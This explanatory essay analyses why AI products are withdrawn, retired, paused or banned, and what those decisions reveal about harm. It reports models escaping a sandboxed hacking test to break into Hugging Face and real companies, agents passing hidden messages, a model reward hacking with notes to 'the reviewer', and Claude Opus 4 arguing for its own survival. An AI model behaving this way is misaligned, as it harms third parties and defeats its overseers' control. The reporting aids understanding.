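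Meta's release of its language model Llama in February 2023 suggests that the criticism of Galactica affected the company more than the model's hallucinations did. Llama could also hallucinate, but Meta released it and required researchers to apply for access. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, said the company restricted access because people had thrown "vitriol" at it over Galactica.

In July 2025 Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, posted antisemitic messages on X (formerly Twitter), praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". Tay had behaved in much the same way on the same social network. xAI deleted posts and briefly stopped Grok from replying in text. It later blamed an update that had been live for 16 hours and said it had removed the code responsible. The day after the posts, it launched a new model, Grok 4.

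Around the start of 2026, users had Grok alter photographs of real people, including some children, to make sexualised images. xAI first restricted image generation on X to paying subscribers, and later in January said it had blocked edits that put real people in revealing clothing. Some governments blocked Grok in the meantime, but xAI kept it running with restrictions. Google had switched off a Gemini feature for six months because it produced inaccurate historical scenes, which did far less serious harm to anyone than Grok's images did to the people in them.

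### Models that broke into real systems

Some of the most serious incidents of 2026 happened during tests, and the developers were quicker to stop the tests than the models.

In July, OpenAI models escaped from an isolated environment during a test of their hacking skills and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data, to look for the answers to the test. OpenAI (2026) identified two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable, unreleased one. It deactivated and encrypted the unreleased model and restricted researchers' access to it. It did not announce that it was withdrawing GPT-5.6 Sol, which SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI says its own AI models broke out of testing* (2026) describes as its latest publicly available model.

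There is a reasonable case for treating the two models differently. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the unreleased model was responsible for most of the break-in, while copies of GPT-5.6 Sol reproduced one exploit and put some private test data in a public dataset. OpenAI also ran the test without safeguards that it uses when it offers models to the public. But the unreleased model had no customers and OpenAI says it never intended to release it, so locking it away cost much less than withdrawing GPT-5.6 Sol would have. Severity, available safeguards and commercial value all favour the same decision, so an outsider can't tell which of them mattered.

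OpenAI's disclosure on 21 July prompted Anthropic to search the records of its own hacking tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) says that the company stopped all such tests on 23 July, the day the search began, and had found three break-ins by the next day. The two victims it could reach had not noticed the break-ins. In September, Anthropic's fuller report, *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, added a fourth case from January. In each case, the test's instructions had told Claude that it had no internet access, but a configuration error had left it connected.

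Four models were involved, and they behaved differently:

| Model | What it did |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Recognised that its target was a real company, assumed the company was part of the exercise, and got into its customer-facing systems and a database |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published a malicious software package that 15 real systems installed, then used leaked credentials to enter a security company's database |
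| Internal research model | Broke into one company's application, then stopped when it realised the target was real |
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Broke into outside systems after it was unable to abort its task |

Anthropic did not announce that it was withdrawing any released models. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the company instead paused the tests, and it paused the riskier parts of training for several weeks. It added a monitor that can block an action before it happens, then restarted the tests and most of the training. At the end of August, some partners still had access to Mythos 5 without its hacking safeguards, and Anthropic was writing rules for them to follow.

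Anthropic kept the models running because, it argues, they are unlikely to take severely harmful actions in ordinary use, where nobody has told Claude to attack anything. It also argues that the safeguards on its public model, Claude Fable 5, would have blocked the three incidents it studied in depth. If that is right, the models are much less harmful when customers use them than they were in the tests. Anthropic did not consider the incidents minor. In a recreation of the kind of test that had gone wrong, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1.

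But the company's explanation changed within weeks. In July it described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than a fault in the models, and it was somewhat reassured that the research model had decided to stop. By September it had concluded that Mythos 5 had explained away strong evidence that it was on the real internet. When researchers reran the research model from points in its record, it usually carried on attacking. A learner that relied on the July explanation would have underestimated what was wrong with the models.

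### Which explanation fits best?

Severity, visibility, commercial value and ease of repair could each explain why companies stop some products and keep others. Five of the comparisons above offer a rough test. The first case in each row drew the harsher response, and the cells show whether each explanation would have predicted that.

| Comparison | Severity | Visibility | Commercial value | Ease of repair |
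|---|---|---|---|---|
| Galactica and ChatGPT | No clear difference | No | Only in hindsight | No clear difference |
| Tay and Grok's offensive posts | No clear difference | No clear difference | Yes | Yes |
| Gemini's and Grok's images | No | No clear difference | Unclear | Yes |
| Tessa in May 2023 and in October 2022 | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| OpenAI's unreleased model and GPT-5.6 Sol | Yes | No clear difference | Yes | Yes |

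Ease of repair best explains which products were pulled, but outsiders have to judge it mainly from what the companies did. Google could perhaps have put a crude filter on Gemini within days, as xAI did with Grok. If so, the six-month pause reflects a higher standard for a fix rather than a harder problem.

Severity predicts two of the five comparisons, but not the one where the difference in harm is clearest. Visibility separates only the two Tessa complaints, because nearly everything else in the table was already in the news. Visibility better explains when a company acts than which product it stops.

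Commercial value seems to matter, though Tessa is an exception, since NEDA pulled it just as the charity was about to depend on it more. The products companies gave up include a free demo, a Twitter experiment, single features and an update with a ready replacement. None of the developers here withdrew its main product. The decision may therefore depend on how much a company would lose by stopping, which reflects both the product's commercial value and how easily it can be repaired. A company will stop a product over mild harm or embarrassment if it would lose little, but needs a much stronger reason if it would lose a lot. By that logic, the withdrawal of a flagship model would be far better evidence of harm than any of these cases.

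A preference for keeping valuable products is partly reasonable. People pay for products that help them, so a popular system is likely to have larger benefits to weigh against its harms. But popularity can be a poor guide to benefit, as with the GPT-4o update, which users liked partly for the quality that made it harmful.

### When publicity reveals real harm

Withdrawals can be evidence of harm even if publicity prompts most of them. Maxwell's screenshots, which became a news story, were evidence that Tessa gave dangerous advice. Grok's posts and the sexualised images were news because they were harmful. OpenAI's own tests missed the sycophancy that became obvious once millions of people had the update, and the company says real-world use helps it find such problems.

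Suppose that 40% of harmful products and 10% of harmless ones attract bad publicity, and that companies consider only the publicity, pulling 80% of products that attract it and 5% of the rest. They then pull 35% of harmful products and 12.5% of harmless ones, a likelihood ratio of 2.8. A shutdown is therefore almost as strong evidence of harm as in the example of 1,000 systems, where the ratio was 3, even though no company examined its products for harm.

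The publicity itself has a ratio of 4, so a learner would do better to read the news than to watch the withdrawals. If the companies know only what the learner then knows, their withdrawals add no information. In practice, companies often investigate after a complaint and find out more, so their decisions do add some. The Instagram feature is closer to the first case, because Meta already knew how it worked.

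The value of publicity also depends on what people choose to be angry about. Historical inaccuracies in pictures are easy to see and share. The victims Anthropic reached had not known about the Claude break-ins, so they could not have complained.

Companies sometimes act on a fault before the public knows about it. In February 2026 Anthropic discarded three days of training on a model called Claude Mythos Preview because the model was learning to earn rewards without doing its tasks properly. It had begun writing notes to "the reviewer" on tasks that never mentioned one. Anthropic went back to an earlier copy and changed the training tasks, but didn't describe the episode publicly until August. Decisions like this may be better evidence of a fault than a public withdrawal, since there was no bad press to escape. But the public records available to a learner include only the decisions that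 companies choose to describe.

### Repair as an alternative to removal

A company that leaves a harmful product running may be fixing it, and that can be the better choice. If Cass had switched Tessa off in October 2022 because of a few lines about snacks, users would have lost a programme that researchers had built and tested to help prevent eating disorders. OpenAI removed most of the problem with GPT-4o within a day by restoring the previous version, while people kept using ChatGPT. As far as anyone knew then, shutting down the whole product would have prevented little extra harm in either case.

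Repairs complicate the learner's task, because a repaired product is still running. Suppose companies treat harmful and harmless products as follows:

| | Removed | Repaired | Left alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 20% | 50% | 30% |
| Harmless | 5% | 10% | 85% |

Suppose one product in ten is harmful. A learner that sees only whether a product is still running will put the chance of harm for a running product at about 9%, barely below the initial 10%. A learner that can also see repairs will put the chance at about 4% for a product the company left alone and 36% for the earlier version of a product it repaired.

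A product can still be harmful after a repair. Two rounds of fixes to Tessa did not prevent the calorie advice, and xAI's fix for the July 2025 fault was unrelated to the images that followed six months later.

The starkest example is how OpenAI responded to warning signs before the Hugging Face break-in. In late May 2026 one of its teams noticed that AI agents in training were exchanging messages through an internal software store and reaching the internet without permission. On 4 July heavy use by the agents crashed the store. Security staff, who did not understand how significant the messages were, blocked one route of attack, removed exposed credentials and rebuilt the store. OpenAI then restarted its hacking tests without changing the agents' behaviour. By 8 July the agents had found a new way to leave each other messages, and three days later they were running commands on Hugging Face's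 servers.

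## Why do developers retire models or pause new ones?

Withdrawals like those of Tay and Tessa are unusual. Most AI models go offline because their developer has replaced them, and the developer usually announces the date weeks or months ahead. Developers eventually retire nearly every model, harmful or not, so a retirement alone has a likelihood ratio close to 1. Retirements could still be informative if developers retired harmful models sooner or gave harm as the reason.

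### How a retirement works

Software developers connect their programs to a model through an application programming interface (API). Before OpenAI or Anthropic retires a model, it announces an end date, emails the customers who use the model and recommends a replacement. The model works as before until that date, after which requests to it fail. In *Deprecations*, OpenAI promises at least six months' notice for ordinary models and at least three for specialised versions, but warns that previews may get only two weeks. Anthropic promises at least 60 days for any publicly released model.

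A retired model may still be running somewhere. OpenAI sometimes lets customers keep using one by arranging dedicated capacity. Amazon and Google offer Claude models through their cloud services and can choose different retirement dates from Anthropic's. Chat apps also have separate schedules. Hong reports in *Anthropic Has Been Interviewing Its Models Before Retiring Them* that Claude Sonnet 4.5 was due to leave the menu of Anthropic's chat app on 15 May 2026, but developers could use it until 30 November. A learner would have to decide which of these dates counts as the shutdown.

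The model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, survive unless the developer deletes them. A retirement is therefore usually reversible.

### What an old model costs

A developer has to keep a model's weights loaded on expensive chips even when few people are using it. The chips can process many requests to the same model together, so a rarely used model costs more per answer than a busy one. Engineers also have to maintain each model. This explains why Anthropic retires models to free capacity, and why OpenAI cited "declining usage" for a round of retirements it announced in September 2025.

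The developer weighs these costs against the income it would lose by retiring the model. Most users of an old model will switch to its replacement, so the developer loses income only from those who would leave altogether. Suppose keeping a model available costs $2 million a month and each user is worth $10 a month. The developer should keep the model only if more than 200,000 people would leave without it, even if millions use it. Harm affects this calculation only if it drives users away or costs the company money in some other way, such as through lawsuits.

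A harmful model could even stay in use longer than a harmless one, because a model that flatters people may win devoted users. Suppose developers retire 90% of harmless models within 18 months but only 60% of harmful ones, because retiring some of the harmful ones would drive users away. The likelihood ratio for harm is then 0.67 (60/90), so a learner should treat retirement within 18 months as weak evidence that the model was harmless.

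### Nine retirements and their stated reasons

The table below lists every general-purpose language model from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google that dates from January to May 2025 and had been retired by 5 December 2026. It leaves out previews and versions specialised for tasks such as speech or search. OpenAI and Anthropic put a version date in each model's name, usually close to the release date. Google's *Gemini deprecations* gives the release dates of its two models, and AI Tools History Archive's *Google Gemini 2.0 Flash models* gives their retirement dates.

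| Model | Version or release date | Retired | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o3-mini | 31 January 2025 | 23 October 2026 | Reliability, simpler choice of models |
| OpenAI o1-pro | 19 March 2025 | 23 October 2026 | Reliability, simpler choice of models |
| OpenAI GPT-4.1 nano | 14 April 2025 | 23 October 2026 | Reliability, simpler choice of models |
| OpenAI o4-mini | 16 April 2025 | 23 October 2026 | Reliability, simpler choice of models |
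| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 19 February 2025 | 19 February 2026 | Capacity for new models |
| Claude Opus 4 | 14 May 2025 | 15 June 2026 | Capacity for new models |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 14 May 2025 | 15 June 2026 | Capacity for new models |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 5 February 2025 | 1 June 2026 | None |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite | 25 February 2025 | 1 June 2026 | None |

Google gives no reason for its two retirements, and none of the seven stated reasons mentions harm. Anthropic gives the same general reason for all its retirements, including the 20 Claude versions it had retired by December 2026. OpenAI's page carried 33 announcements in August 2026, some about features rather than models. Most give no reason, and none mentions harm.

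Both companies introduce their lists by describing the models they launch as "safer and more capable". That description compares new models with old ones and covers every retirement, so a learner can't use it to identify which old models were harmful.

A count of zero reflects only the reasons developers give. A company that retired a model partly because it was harmful would have good reason not to say so, especially if people were suing.

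Retirement dates seem to follow a schedule regardless of harmful incidents, so they probably don't reveal anything the announcements leave out. Anthropic has promised not to retire Claude Mythos 5 before 9 June 2027, even though the model published a malicious software package during a hacking test. Claude Fable 5, which has stronger safeguards, has the same date. Opus 4.7, which broke into a real company's systems in another test, is also still active. Opus 4.5, which Anthropic did not name in its reports on those incidents, retires in January.

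Short notice is not a reliable sign of harm either. In March 2023 OpenAI shut down its Codex models, which wrote computer code, three days after announcing it, and gave no safety reason. In October 2026 it gave three months' notice for several models, including GPT-4.1 and two versions of GPT-4o, although its policy allows less than six months only for safety or compliance concerns. OpenAI mentioned no danger, and the same batch included GPT-4o mini and GPT-4.1 mini, so it was more likely retiring a whole generation of models than responding to a hidden danger.

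### The retirement of GPT-4o

OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 7 August 2025, the day it launched GPT-5. Many users protested, some because they preferred the older model for creative writing, and others because they missed its warmth or had come to think of it as a friend. Within days OpenAI restored it for paying subscribers. The company removed it from ChatGPT permanently on 13 February 2026, explaining that only 0.1% of users still chose it each day. ChatGPT has hundreds of millions of users, so that could still be several hundred thousand people.

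By then GPT-4o had also been accused of much worse than the flattery that led OpenAI to roll back its April 2025 update. Families had sued OpenAI, alleging that the model had encouraged relatives to kill themselves or fed their delusions. OpenAI denied responsibility for the death in the first case.

Users who wanted to keep GPT-4o described the comfort it gave them, and a measure of net harm has to count that comfort as a benefit. Critics saw people's distress at losing a chatbot as a sign that they had become dependent on it. We therefore can't tell from the protest whether the model did more harm than good. OpenAI did learn from it that some paying customers might leave, and that alone could explain why the company restored the model.

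The length of time developers kept access to GPT-4o makes it even harder to read the final retirement as a judgment about harm. On 18 November 2025 OpenAI announced that it would close the API's chat version of the model, which it did on 17 February 2026, four days after removing GPT-4o from ChatGPT. VentureBeat noted that developers had about three months to migrate. OpenAI now promises the same notice for specialised chat versions when safety is not a concern. The original GPT-4o, from May 2024, stayed available to developers until 23 October 2026, and two later versions are due to close on 14 January 2027, eleven months after the ChatGPT retirement.

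If OpenAI had thought GPT-4o dangerous in every setting, it would presumably have closed all the versions together. That it kept the other versions open much longer is therefore good evidence against a general danger. It is much weaker evidence against a danger to ChatGPT's users, because the alleged harm came from long, personal conversations in ChatGPT, and a developer who uses the model to sort invoices runs little risk of that kind. Low usage, legal risk and concern for ChatGPT's users would each have led OpenAI to the same decision in February 2026, but of these, OpenAI gave only low usage as a reason.

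The first removal of GPT-4o, in August 2025, may be more useful to a learner than the second, because OpenAI reversed it. If the company had removed the model to protect people, complaints from those most attached to it would have been a poor reason to bring it back. The reversal suggests that OpenAI was mainly trying to simplify its product, or that it gave its customers' wishes more weight than any worries it had.

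### Anthropic's commitments to old models

Anthropic acknowledges that when it retires a model, users who value that model have to switch to another and researchers can no longer study the old one. It also says that retirement creates risks to safety and to the models' welfare, if they have any.

Retiring a model carries a safety risk because the model may behave badly to avoid being replaced. In tests with fictional scenarios, Claude Opus 4 argued for its own survival when it faced replacement, and sometimes took harmful steps when it had no acceptable way to object. In November 2025 Anthropic therefore committed to keeping the weights of every publicly released model for at least as long as the company exists. It also promised to interview each model before retirement and record any preferences it has about future models, but did not commit to acting on them.

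These commitments haven't slowed the retirements. Anthropic retired eight Claude models between January and November 2026. It gave about six months' notice for Claude 2 and Claude Opus 3, but for every retirement announced since December 2025 it has given 60 to 62 days, close to the minimum. The commitments do affect what happens to a model after retirement. Anthropic retired Opus 3 from general API access in January 2026 but kept it available to paying users of its chat app.

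Anthropic hopes to make its other past models publicly available again. A company would be unlikely to want this for models it had retired as harmful, so this supports Anthropic's claim that it retires models because of limited capacity. Keeping the weights also makes a mistaken retirement less serious, because the company can reverse it. A developer therefore needs less reason to retire a model than to destroy it, so an AI should infer less from a retirement.

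### Pausing before anything has gone wrong

Unlike retirement, a precautionary pause may come before a model exists. On 30 November 2026, Amodei (2026) announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic, which he runs, had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training. The company wanted time to protect the model's weights from theft and to improve its alignment, which roughly means how well its behaviour matches human values and intentions. He wrote that no safety or security incident had prompted the delay, nor any credible concern that one had occurred.

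Anthropic also paused the general release of new frontier models, the most capable ones, until its filters against misuse improve. Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, describes the pause as a way to let safety measures keep up with development. Models already on sale remained available.

Both decisions differ from the pauses of the previous summer, when Anthropic and OpenAI stopped some training in response to observed harm, after their models had broken into real systems. The November delay can only reflect harm that Anthropic expected, because nobody has seen the next model do anything.

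A simple calculation shows what such a pause reveals. Let p be the chance that the new model causes a disaster, D the cost of that disaster to the company, r the share of the risk that the extra safety work would remove, and c the cost of the delay. A company that cares only about these things pauses if

p × r × D > c

Suppose a six-week pause costs $1 billion, a disaster would cost $200 billion, and the safety work done during the pause would remove a tenth of the risk. A company that pauses must then think the chance of disaster is above 5%. If the work would remove half the risk, the company would pause at any chance above 1%. A pause may therefore reflect confidence in the safety work as much as fear of the model. A company that saw grave danger but thought six weeks of work would not reduce it would have no reason to choose a six-week pause.

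The inference also depends on c, and outsiders disagree about how much Anthropic loses from the delay. In the comments on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), the user Archimedes wondered whether the company had just finished a round of pretraining and would have spent the next weeks on later stages of training anyway. If so, c is close to zero and we learn almost nothing from the pause. Another commenter, RogerDearnaley, pointed to sacrifices that are harder to fake, such as moving researchers to safety work. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that Anthropic had already moved dozens of technical staff and was moving more than 100 others, including senior leaders, from the teams that build its models.

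Investors did not seem to mind. Anthropic's shares rose by about 7% when the market opened after the announcement, whereas carmakers that led a cluster of recalls lost about 0.9%. One morning's trading is weak evidence, but a company might pause with little concern about harm if doing so makes it look responsible and its shares go up. Anthropic had other reasons to want to look responsible. It had listed on the stock market eleven days earlier, and Nolan reports that more than 100 protesters had gathered outside its headquarters that day. Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) points out that the company's earlier call for the industry to slow down or pause, made in June, came days after it had reportedly filed to go public.

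Anthropic may have learned something new even though there had been no incident. Over the weekend before the announcement, rumours spread that the company had used AI to find ways of defeating encryption. On 5 December Anthropic and OpenAI announced that unreleased models had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet, though the companies saw no immediate threat to the public. It isn't known whether this affected the delay. But a discovery like that could raise a company's estimate of p even if nothing had gone wrong, and outsiders would see only the pause.

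Even if the concern is genuine, it may have little to do with how the model would behave. Stronger security protects against thieves, and better filters against malicious customers. An AI that took the pauses as evidence about its own conduct would be partly mistaken, because whether a model is harmful can depend on its filters. The release pause also covers every new frontier model, so an AI can't use it to learn how those models differ.

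### How competition affects a pause

Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. Critics think the delay is far too short to make much difference to safety. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated that it would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. The group's response, *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Lifland, 2026), argues that reducing the risk to a very low level would take many years of slowdown and probably an agreement with China. These views are compatible, since one company can lose much of its lead through a delay that barely slows the field.

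Competition raises c, which affects what a learner can infer from a developer's decision to pause or continue. Suppose one in ten planned models is dangerous. Without rivals, developers pause 80% of the dangerous models and 20% of the safe ones. With rivals close behind, they pause only when they are very worried, which stops 20% of the dangerous models and 2% of the safe ones.

| | Likelihood ratio of a pause | Chance of danger after a pause | Chance of danger without a pause |
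|---|---|---|---|
| No close rivals | 4 | 31% | 3% |
| Close rivals | 10 | 53% | 8% |

Competition makes a pause stronger evidence of danger if pausing is costly, but it also makes pauses rare. The learner can then infer very little from a decision to go ahead, and developers go ahead with most of the dangerous models.

A developer may go ahead with a model that it considers dangerous. RogerDearnaley describes a company that thinks AI has about an 80% chance of turning out well if the company builds it quickly, but only 60% if a rival does. By that estimate, stopping alone would make a good outcome less likely, even though the company sees a one-in-five chance of disaster if it continues. Amodei similarly rejects a complete halt, partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not "build AI first". He adds that Anthropic would stop if it believed that AI could not be built safely. A learner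 that assumed no one would build AI if such a company stopped would overestimate how safe the company thinks its models are.

Rivals can also improve each other's safety practices. Amodei describes a "race to the top", in which companies copy one another's safety practices to attract staff and customers. He tells new recruits to let the companies they turned down know which practice made them choose Anthropic. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) objects that a company at the front also pushes its rivals to build faster. If companies do copy one another this way, several may pause at about the same time, and a learner should not count their pauses as independent judgments. The same applies when one carmaker's recall follows another's.

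Commercial pressure can also undo a commitment to pause. PC Gamer reports that Anthropic dropped an earlier promise to stop developing more powerful models if its safeguards weren't ready, reasoning that it made little sense to stop while competitors carried on. Outsiders also may not know whether a company that announces a pause has stopped. Anthropic warned in its June appeal that training runs are much easier to hide than missile silos and that "the incentive to defect quietly is enormous", as quoted in The Executive Brief's *Anthropic says slow AI sprints as it files a confidential IPO*.

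## When do governments decide which systems stop?

A government may order a model stopped over milder harm than would lead a company to withdraw it, because the company usually gives up some of its own revenue and the government doesn't. Governments may also act for legal, military or political reasons that have little to do with what the model does. But their orders tend to include a legal ground, an alleged harm and sometimes conditions for return, which makes them easier to interpret than a company's statement.

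| Order | Legal ground | Harm alleged | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Italy, ChatGPT, March 2023 | EU data protection law | Using people's data without notice or a legal basis | Access returned in a month, after new notices and opt-outs |
| Italy, DeepSeek, January 2025 | EU data protection law | Similar, with data stored in China | DeepSeek denied that the law applied to it |
| South Korea, DeepSeek, February 2025 | National privacy law | Sending users' data abroad without consent | Downloads resumed in ten weeks, after new privacy terms |
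| Australia, DeepSeek on government devices, February 2025 | Government security rules | Risk to national security | The ban named no fix |
| Indonesia and Malaysia, Grok, January 2026 | Rules on online content | Sexualised images of real people | Access returned within about three weeks, after limits on editing photographs |
| US Department of War, Claude, March 2026 | Two laws on supply chain risk | Anthropic might disable or alter Claude | One court set aside one designation, and another court upheld the other |
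| US Commerce Department, two Claude models, June 2026 | Restrictions on use by foreign nationals | Hackers might exploit the models | The department lifted the restrictions after 18 days |

### Italy's block on ChatGPT

On 20 March 2023, a bug in ChatGPT showed some users the titles of other people's conversations. Italy's data protection regulator, the Garante, opened an inquiry after press reports about the bug, according to its later decision fining OpenAI, *Provvedimento 2 novembre 2024 n. 755* (2024). On 30 March, the Garante ordered OpenAI to stop processing the personal data of people in Italy.

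Besides the bug, the Garante objected that OpenAI hadn't told people it was using their data, had no clear legal basis for training on it, sometimes produced false information about them and didn't check users' ages. Publicity therefore explains the timing of the Garante's action in March 2023, but not its findings. IRIS Legal Observations, a European bulletin on media law, records that OpenAI itself, rather than the Garante, blocked Italian users in response to the order.

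In April, the Garante's *ChatGPT* gave OpenAI until the end of the month to make changes. ChatGPT became available again in Italy on 28 April. By then, according to the law firm Lewis Silkin (2023), OpenAI had published a page telling users and non-users how it used personal data in training. The Decoder's *ChatGPT reinstated in Italy, but OpenAI still under review* (2023) adds that people could now keep their data out of training. The Garante let ChatGPT return even though OpenAI said it could not yet correct false statements about people. OpenAI offered to delete them instead.

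The changes that ended the block affected what OpenAI told people and what people could refuse, but left the model's answers much as they were. This suggests that an AI would be mostly wrong to take the block as a judgment on its answers.

The Garante had treated at least one similar product the same way. In February 2023 it ordered the American maker of Replika, a companion chatbot, to stop processing Italians' data. Regulators elsewhere in the European Union enforced the same law but left ChatGPT available.

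The Garante fined OpenAI €15 million in November 2024, and a Rome court annulled the fine on 18 March 2026. The marketing news site PPC Land reported that the court based its judgment almost entirely on a procedural point. The court held that Italy had no right to judge OpenAI, and it didn't decide whether the company had broken the law. A learner therefore shouldn't treat the annulment as evidence that the original complaint was mistaken.

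### DeepSeek and its country of origin

DeepSeek, a Chinese company, released a chatbot in January 2025 that briefly became one of the most downloaded apps in the world. The company stored users' data in China, according to its privacy policy. Within weeks, several governments had restricted the chatbot, some over how it handled data and others over who it might have to share that data with.

Privacy regulators in Italy and South Korea both restricted DeepSeek. Italy's regulator, the Garante, asked DeepSeek what data it collected and where it kept them. DeepSeek replied that it didn't operate in Italy and that European law didn't apply to it. The Garante then ordered it to stop processing Italians' data. South Korea's regulator had new downloads suspended in February, while existing users kept their access. It found that DeepSeek had sent users' data, including the text of their prompts,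 to companies in China and the United States without consent. DeepSeek changed its terms, and downloads resumed on 28 April.

DeepSeek's Chinese origin can't have been the whole reason South Korea suspended it in February, because the suspension was lifted in April and its origin hadn't changed. Origin can't explain Italy's order either, since the Garante had used the same law against two American companies. One of them, OpenAI, cooperated and was back in a month, while DeepSeek disputed the regulator's authority.

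Taiwan and Australia restricted DeepSeek on security grounds, and only for government use. Taiwan's digital ministry described it as a Chinese product that endangered national information security. Australia's government called its approach "country-agnostic" and based on risk. But neither government named a change that DeepSeek could make to have the restriction lifted, which suggests that they objected to the company's position under Chinese law. That law requires organisations to assist state intelligence work, so an app's origin can be evidence of risk even if nobody has found that it leaks data.

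Critics of such bans point out that American chatbots also collect a lot of personal data, yet foreign governments rarely ban them. This somewhat weakens the privacy argument for the bans, but weakens the security argument less, because a government has reason to treat an ally's intelligence services differently from a rival's.

The concern was mostly about DeepSeek's app. DeepSeek had published its models' weights, so anyone with enough computing power could run them without sending data to China. The model would give much the same answers on a computer in Canberra without the main danger, so a ban on the app is poor evidence about the model.

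### The blocks on Grok

The blocks on Grok had more to do with what the system did, which was to make sexualised images of real people. Indonesia blocked Grok on 10 January 2026, Malaysia did so a day later, and the Philippines followed within the week. Indonesia's communications minister called such images a serious violation of human rights and dignity. Malaysia's regulator said it had sent notices to X and xAI, and that their replies relied mainly on users reporting abuse.

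Indonesia and Malaysia routinely block pornographic websites, so they treated Grok much like other sources of such images. All three countries restored access after X or xAI promised or introduced limits on the images. Malaysia did so on 23 January. Indonesia followed on 1 February and warned that it would block Grok again if the violations continued.

Britain and the European Union left Grok available, but they didn't consider it harmless. Britain's communications regulator opened a formal investigation on 12 January, and the European Commission opened one two weeks later. Both can impose large fines, so they can press a company without cutting off its users. A country with less influence over xAI may have had few options besides a block. An AI that counted only blocks would conclude that governments disagreed about the harm, when they mostly disagreed about the remedy.

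### The Pentagon's exclusion of Claude

Anthropic and the US Department of War (the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense) were in a dispute over a contract. In late 2025 the department asked Anthropic to permit all lawful uses of its models. Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept two, on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, because it didn't think Claude was safe for either. It refused for the final time on 26 February 2026. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, announced that the company was a supply chain risk, meaning a supplier that could compromise military systems.

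Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing the two restrictions and couldn't see how the department used Claude, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). The government also conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. Yet it excluded only Claude, so we can infer almost nothing from the exclusion about how Claude behaves.

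The government was concerned about whether it could rely on the supplier, because an army that builds its systems around a product needs to know the product will work in a war. Emil Michael, the official who wrote the risk assessment, cited an episode in which an Anthropic executive questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a military operation. Anthropic suggested this was a misunderstanding. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, defends the department on similar grounds, arguing that a supplier that reserves control over lawful military uses creates operational uncertainty.

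Judge Rita Lin, who heard the California case, concluded that this was a pretext. Michael's memo was four pages long and came after the announcements it was supposed to justify. In a declaration on 17 March he warned that Anthropic might shut Claude off during an operation, but a week later he relied only on the risk of a tampered update. Hegseth had also threatened to force Anthropic to supply Claude because it was essential to national security, which is hard to reconcile with fear of sabotage. On 4 March, the day after the formal designation, Michael wrote to Anthropic that the two sides were "very close" to a deal. On 27 August Lin ruled that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for criticising it in public.

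A month later, the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, upheld a separate designation two to one. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) explains that the two designations rest on different laws. The law in the California case covers sabotage by an "adversary", while the other covers "any person" who might manipulate a product so that it stops working. The majority held that motive doesn't matter under the second law. In its view, because Anthropic trains every new version of Claude, it could change what the department relied on, even with good intentions. Judge Henderson dissented, warning that the next supplier would have to accept the government's terms or risk the same label.

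The courts disagreed about why the government excluded Claude, as well as about the law. Lin found that the government was punishing speech, while the appeals court found that it was responding to a refused contract term. Neither reason was that the model had done something dangerous. An AI that read the exclusion as a judgment on its conduct might wrongly learn that people object to limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons, when the government had rejected one company's terms.

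The number of agencies involved could also mislead a learner. Lin identified eight federal agencies, besides the Department of War, that had ordered an end to their use of Anthropic's products. They were following one presidential instruction, which State Department staff acknowledged with the words "per POTUS". If the agencies had decided separately, and each order had a likelihood ratio of 3, the eight orders together would raise a 10% chance of harm to more than 99%.

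The case is still open. Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* records that Anthropic asked for a rehearing by the full appeals court on 13 October. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) writes that the court will probably agree, because it has reversed rulings in the executive's favour in three major cases since 2018.

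### The June restrictions on Claude

A second US action against Claude was more closely connected to harm. On 12 June 2026, the Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from using Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, days after their release. Anthropic said this forced it to take both models down for everyone. According to AP's *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Claude models after cybersecurity alarm* (2026), Anthropic traced the government's concern to researchers at Amazon, who had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards that let the model find software vulnerabilities and potentially exploit them.

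The restrictions ended on 30 June. Fable 5 became widely available, but the more powerful Mythos 5 returned only for US organisations that the government had approved. OpenAI had meanwhile limited the release of GPT-5.6 Sol at the administration's request. The government was cautious about powerful models from two rival companies, and more cautious about the stronger of Anthropic's two, roughly as one would expect if it was responding to what the models could do.

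The scope of the shutdown is less informative, because Anthropic cut off more access than the government had objected to. The government objected to foreign users, but Anthropic withdrew the models altogether, so Americans lost access too. OpenAI had likewise responded to an order about data by blocking ChatGPT.

### What disagreement between countries reveals

A chatbot behaves in much the same way wherever people use it, but the same behaviour can do more harm in one place than in another. So if one country blocks a chatbot and another doesn't, harm may still be the reason for the difference.

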